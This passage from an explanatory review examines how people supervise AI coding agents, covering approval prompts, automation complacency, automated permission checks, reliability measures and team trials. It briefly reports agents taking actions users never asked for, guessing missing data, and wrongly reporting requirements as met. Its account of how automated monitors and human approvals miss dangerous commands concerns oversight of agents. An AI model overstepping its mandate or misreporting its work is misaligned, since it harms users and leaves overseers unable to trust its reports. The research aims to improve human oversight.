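With over 1,000 testers, chance could shift the overall rate by only about two percentage points. It is much less certain how well the rate applies to ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own code, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product, and no outside group has repeated the experiment yet.

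The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who saw it late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest, and they might have missed it early on too.

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance to a booking. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Among them, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

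These actions were much milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. But the contrast suggests that people can be a useful check when they understand what they are approving. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and the whole study took about 11 minutes.

When coding agents ask for approval, they usually show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine even though the script may contain anything. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and file systems. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't told the user enough to make an informed decision.

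This may also be why users reject so many plans. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users have opinions about the work. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Users may therefore reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger.

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in Yan's experiment. For a second group of 44, an automated reviewer let eight harmless actions through, leaving ten for them to decide on. They blocked about 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A third group of 35 wrote rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time.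 People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence of how many unwanted actions they stop.

### Trust or habit

Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. It typically sets in when the system has worked well for a while and the person has other things to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves people with the difficult job of watching a system they no longer operate, and that the more rarely it fails, the less practice they get at catching its failures.

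Leaving a prompt unread isn't always complacent, because reading takes time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each request takes 10 seconds. A user who catches every danger spends about 2.8 hours reading for each one she stops. That is worthwhile if the command would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a file that takes ten minutes to restore. If she reads for just as long but catches only 13.6% of the dangers, as the testers did, she spends about 20 hours for each one she stops. A user who knows she is bad at spotting dangers has some reason to stop reading prompts and protect her files in another way.

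Users may therefore approve without looking because the agent has earned their trust or because clicking has become a habit. Trust should lead them to relax after good results but still look closely at the riskiest actions, whereas habit should make their attention fade with repetition, whatever the agent asks to do.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably, and 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain wider powers. But about a third also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something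 and didn't read any of it.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust in the agent. They warn designers not to treat it as a sign that the user would want the same answer next time.

A larger survey gives more reason to suspect habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How carefully developers review an agent's code seems largely unrelated to how closely they check its actions.

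Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. This is the opposite of what one would expect if developers decided what to approve by judging the risk.

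Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more without looking, and they didn't add safeguards to make up for it.

The autonomy developers gave agents also depended more on the developer than on the activity. Wu and colleagues attribute 28% of the variation to differences between developers and only 2% to activities such as testing and planning. If all developers matched autonomy to what agents do well, the activity should matter more. However, part of the remaining 70% may reflect each developer's own view of where her agent is reliable.

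These answers are self-reports, and some of the unchecked approvals will have been for familiar, harmless actions. The researchers also discarded about two thirds of the responses, many because people had finished too quickly to have answered properly. 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's view that users replace one kind of supervision with another. But users can't catch actions this way if the output doesn't show them, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agent had done.

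Anthropic's own figures also show that trust can't explain all unchecked approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions already used full auto-approve in a fifth of them, before many had seen enough results to know how reliable the agent was. Habit and convenience probably account for a large part of unchecked approval, and earned trust for some of the rest. Even that trust may be too high, because users mistake failures they don't notice for successes.

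### When the vendor chooses the setting

Until August 2026, Claude Code users who wanted the agent to act without asking had to set this up themselves, and many did. Anthropic reports that by June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad, such as those that let the agent run any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

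On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. In this mode, an automated check approves or blocks each action, usually without prompting the user. People who had chosen another setting could keep it, and team managers could lock the setting for everyone. Large organisations still had to switch auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

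OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option, called automated review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in which the user approves actions by hand.

Under the new default, users still choose which tasks to give the agent, but they no longer decide how freely it may act unless they change the setting. A rise in automatic approval after August 2026 is therefore weak evidence that users trust their agents more, since they may simply have left the setting alone.

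Anthropic's measurements partly replace the user's own impression. The company justified the new default with an experiment in which the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. An individual user could hardly have found this out, because she would need to see hundreds of dangerous commands and know afterwards which ones she had missed.

By these figures, the testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11%. The check therefore lets through fewer dangerous commands overall, unless it encourages people to run agents so much more that the agents attempt about eight times as many. Willison agrees that automated checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that an 11% failure rate is still a safety problem. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes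 to live systems themselves.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, auto mode's share will be lower if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more often in that mode, even if auto mode prevents no harm. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work.

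A vendor can measure an agent's behaviour far better than any one user can, but it also has a commercial interest in how much users delegate. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, and people who get more done with a product have more reason to pay for it. Vendors can also misjudge how well people check an agent. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described having the agent ask for approval each time as "a safe default". The company's later experiment suggests that the approvals stopped few of the commands that mattered. An error in a default setting can affect more people than one user's misjudgment of her own agent, because the default applies to everyone who leaves it unchanged.

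## What brings judgments closer to measured reliability

To judge an agent well, a user needs to know how often it succeeds at tasks like hers, whether it would succeed again at the same task, and whether she will get a warning before it fails. She can learn only the first from an average success rate, and only if it was measured on tasks like hers.

### What to measure in an agent

Rabanser and colleagues borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

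| Dimension | What the researchers do | What they score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | How far the runs agree in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | Add tool failures, change data formats or reword the instructions | Accuracy under each change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
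| Safety | Have a language model search the logs for broken rules | The share of tasks with no breach, and how severe the breaches are |

If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 60%, for example, its robustness to rewording is 60 / 80, or 0.75. The score for consistency of outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at that task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

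Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, five times per task. Agent A succeeds every time on eight tasks and fails every time on the other two. Agent B succeeds in four of the five runs on every task. As in the earlier examples, a success saves 40 minutes and a failure loses 80.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance that a task it has done once will succeed again | 100% | 80% |
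| Chance of at least one success in two attempts | 80% | 96% |
| Average gain from delegating all ten tasks | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average gain if the user does the tasks it always fails by hand | 32 minutes | 16 minutes |

Once the user knows A's two weak tasks, she can double her gain by doing them herself. B has no weak tasks to avoid, but if its failures are obvious she can run it again, while rerunning A never helps. Consistency is useful mainly because it makes past results a guide to future ones. An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so the score doesn't measure quality.

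Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. Recent models' stated confidence was better calibrated. On the general-assistant tasks, however, they were no better than earlier models at distinguishing their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Most models handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to rewording, so a user may get a different result just by rephrasing a request.

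The overall score excludes safety. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks and every breach is as severe as possible, its safety score is still 0.99, and including it would raise most averages.

How well an agent warns of failure affects how much checking it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In an audit, an agent might have to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also states its confidence, and a rule determines which answers go to a clinician. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits between two systems with nearly the same accuracy. A different type of review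 rule from the one they tested could change which system needs less review.

### Telling people how the agent performs

Giving users a measured success rate is the most direct way to correct their beliefs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that the researchers had described as more accurate. A success rate can help someone choose an agent, but it doesn't show which of the agent's results are wrong, which is why Mira knew the average but couldn't identify any of the bad fixes.

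Showing the AI's confidence in each answer could help people judge its reliability. In an experiment from *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), 94 people predicted from personal profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a simple statistical model. Some also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated. Compared with the others, they made fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong but more when it was right, and they were no more accurate overall.

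Feedback on outcomes has stronger effects. Jones and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were about equal, at 38% and 48%.

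Feedback corrected students' beliefs about a chatbot's reliability more than it reduced their reliance on it. In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed with a chatbot four questions on which they had been confident, then one on which they were unsure. Those whose chatbot had been wrong all four times still adopted its answer to the last question 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. They did so even though, when asked how often it had been wrong on a scale of 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 5.6, while students with the helpful chatbot gave theirs 3.0.

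With more practice, people can also learn to correct for an AI that overstates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether a simulated AI had correctly said which of two colours of dots was more numerous. There were equal numbers of each colour, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. After each judgment, participants learned whether they had been right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% at first to 19% by the end.

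Two features of this experiment made learning much easier than it would be with an agent. First, the AI's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, whereas the confidence of the coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues did so little better than guessing. Users can't learn to identify wrong results from an agent's confidence if it contains no information about which results are wrong. Second, feedback was immediate and always correct, and the whole experiment took about nine minutes. Fifty coding tasks take weeks, and some of their faults appear months later or never.

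The closest test with an agent is Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills used a coding agent for six short tasks, three in each of two rounds. In each round, one piece of the agent's code was correct, one failed the checks that came with the task, and one passed those checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed.

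Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The study had no comparison group that went without the results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants' average confidence on tasks with a hidden defect hardly changed, from 4.17 out of 5 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

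Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how sure they were. The 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they caught it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. A team deciding which results to recheck may therefore learn more from asking how carefully someone looked than how sure she is.

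Skill at the task also mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. People who often delegated to AI did no better than those who rarely did.

Calibrating people's confidence in themselves is another possible remedy. *Are You Really Sure?* reports that people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was right and follow it when it was wrong. The paper proposes three exercises: thinking of reasons why one's answer could be wrong, betting on it, and seeing a record of one's past over- and underconfidence. The link is only a correlation, and carelessness could have caused both the poor calibration and the mistakes. The programmers' persistent confidence suggests that seeing a few results isn't enough.

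### Making people think before they accept

In psychology, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. The simplest kind makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did when people made single decisions. But three forcing functions failed in an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Committing to an answer first also offers limited protection against a persuasive AI. All the students in the experiments of Jones and colleagues recorded an answer before talking to the chatbot, and many still gave up correct ones.

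*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested these functions on the kind of plan an agent might present. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final opinion, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine that a key step had failed, some did both, and some did neither.

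The evidence that the question about assumptions helps is weak, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it worked best. People who answered it accepted fewer flawed plans than those who imagined a failed step, but the difference from people who answered no questions could have been due to chance. In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the question was associated with less accurate feedback. Participants found imagining a failed step more helpful, although it had the worst results, so users' opinions are a poor way to choose between such measures.

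Explanations help in some cases and do harm in others. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an older study with GPT-3.5, shows that a persuasive explanation can also do harm. It asked 80 people to judge whether difficult claims were true, after showing some of them the model's explanation and others its best arguments for and against the claim.

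| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. Contrasting arguments removed this harm but also made people less accurate when the model was right, because the model could argue well for a false claim. If all mistakes are equally bad, the figures imply that contrasting arguments beat a single explanation only when the model is right less than 60% of the time. The explanations in this study were right 78% of the time. Contrasting arguments are therefore most useful for unreliable systems, or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

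Showing people contrasts in an agent's behaviour may improve their judgments more than giving them contrasting arguments. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants trained an agent by correcting it. Those who watched demonstrations chosen to make contrasts in its behaviour obvious ended up with better agents than those who saw random demonstrations, and they delegated the most. This was also the only group in which participants who chose to delegate had better agents than those who didn't, which is what one would expect if they were judging by real performance.

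Clearer records of an agent's work can make people faster without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In a first study, people asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only half of those users noticed.

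The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people used both the old and new displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks beside each requirement may have reassured them, even where the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

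None of these displays or questions clearly works better than telling people how the agent's work turned out, and neither does matching an agent's wording to its confidence or asking it to look for bugs. The last two improve the signal people get from the agent, but people still need a record of results to know how much to trust that signal.

### A check that a team can run

A team can produce its own record with a smaller version of METR's 2025 trial:

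1. List the tasks before deciding how to do them.
2. For each task, write down how long it should take by hand, how long with the agent, and how likely the agent's result is to be right.
3. Toss a coin to decide whether the task may use the agent, and keep to the result.
4. Record all working time, including prompting, reading, waiting and later corrections.
5. Have somebody who doesn't know which tasks used the agent check a random sample of the results.

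The forecasts record what people believed before the outcome could change their memory of it. The coin toss prevents people from giving the agent only the easy tasks. The team can then compare times with the agent to times by hand, using the by-hand forecasts to correct for task difficulty, as Becker and colleagues did.

Task times vary so much that small effects need many tasks. If they vary as much as the published interval from METR's trial implies, the number of tasks needed in total is roughly

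N = 12 / (ln r)²

where r is the true ratio of the time with the agent to the time without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Half the tasks use the agent. This gives the team an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| True change in completion time with the agent | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | about 1,080 |
| 20% shorter | about 240 |
| 40% shorter | about 46 |
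| 50% shorter | about 25 |

Five people who each finish ten tasks a week would need about five weeks to detect that an agent saves 20% of their time. If each task takes an hour by hand, doing 120 of them without the agent adds 24 hours of work. Testing an agent that halves the time adds only about six hours.

A team can need fewer tasks to show that its belief about an agent is badly wrong than to show whether the agent helps. Suppose the team believes that tasks take 20% less time with the agent, but they actually take 19% longer, as in METR's trial. About 76 tasks would usually be enough to rule out the belief, while detecting the slowdown would take about 400.

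A smaller sample is enough to check quality. If 30 of 40 audited agent results are right, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy is roughly 62% to 88%. A team that had forecast 95% accuracy would know it had overestimated the agent. It could also see whether the results it had doubted were the ones that failed.

Such a check still misses a lot. People may hold back the tasks they most want to give the agent, as many did in METR's second experiment. If someone does other work while the agent runs, the team must decide in advance whether to count hours on the clock or hours of attention. Completion times don't show how valuable the work was. Rare disasters will probably not appear, since 120 agent tasks without one are compatible with a disaster rate of 2.5%. The results go out of date when the agent or the work changes, although repeating the audit of 40 results takes little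 effort.

### Safeguards for when the belief is wrong

The measures so far try to correct the user's belief, but others reduce the harm a false belief can do. In the earlier example, a user thought an agent succeeded 80% of the time when the true figure was 60%, and she lost an average of 8 minutes per task by delegating. If she can undo the agent's changes, so that a failure loses her 20 minutes instead of 80, the threshold for delegating falls from 0.67 to 0.33. She then gains an average of 16 minutes per task, even if she still believes the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

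This works only if she notices the failure while she can still undo it. It also can't help with actions that reach other people, such as the email sent by the agent that Pochampally and colleagues tested.

Limits on an agent's access work even if nobody notices a problem. An agent that can't reach a company's live database can't delete it, however much its user trusts it. Capping the number of steps an agent can take before a person intervenes has a similar effect and seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before human intervention. However, a cap makes a trustworthy agent stop as often as an unreliable one, and limits on access prevent some useful work.

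Automatic tests catch the faults they cover, whatever the user believes, but passing them can also lead users to believe that faulty code is correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every hidden defect had passed the supplied checks, and participants left 43 of 71 in place. For the tax fix, the programmer could write down the correct totals for a few foreign orders before the agent starts, so that she can check the fix against figures that don't depend on the agent's work.

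People who overrate an agent check it too little because they expect few failures, and they may neglect these safeguards for the same reason. An employer or vendor may then have to set the limits for them.
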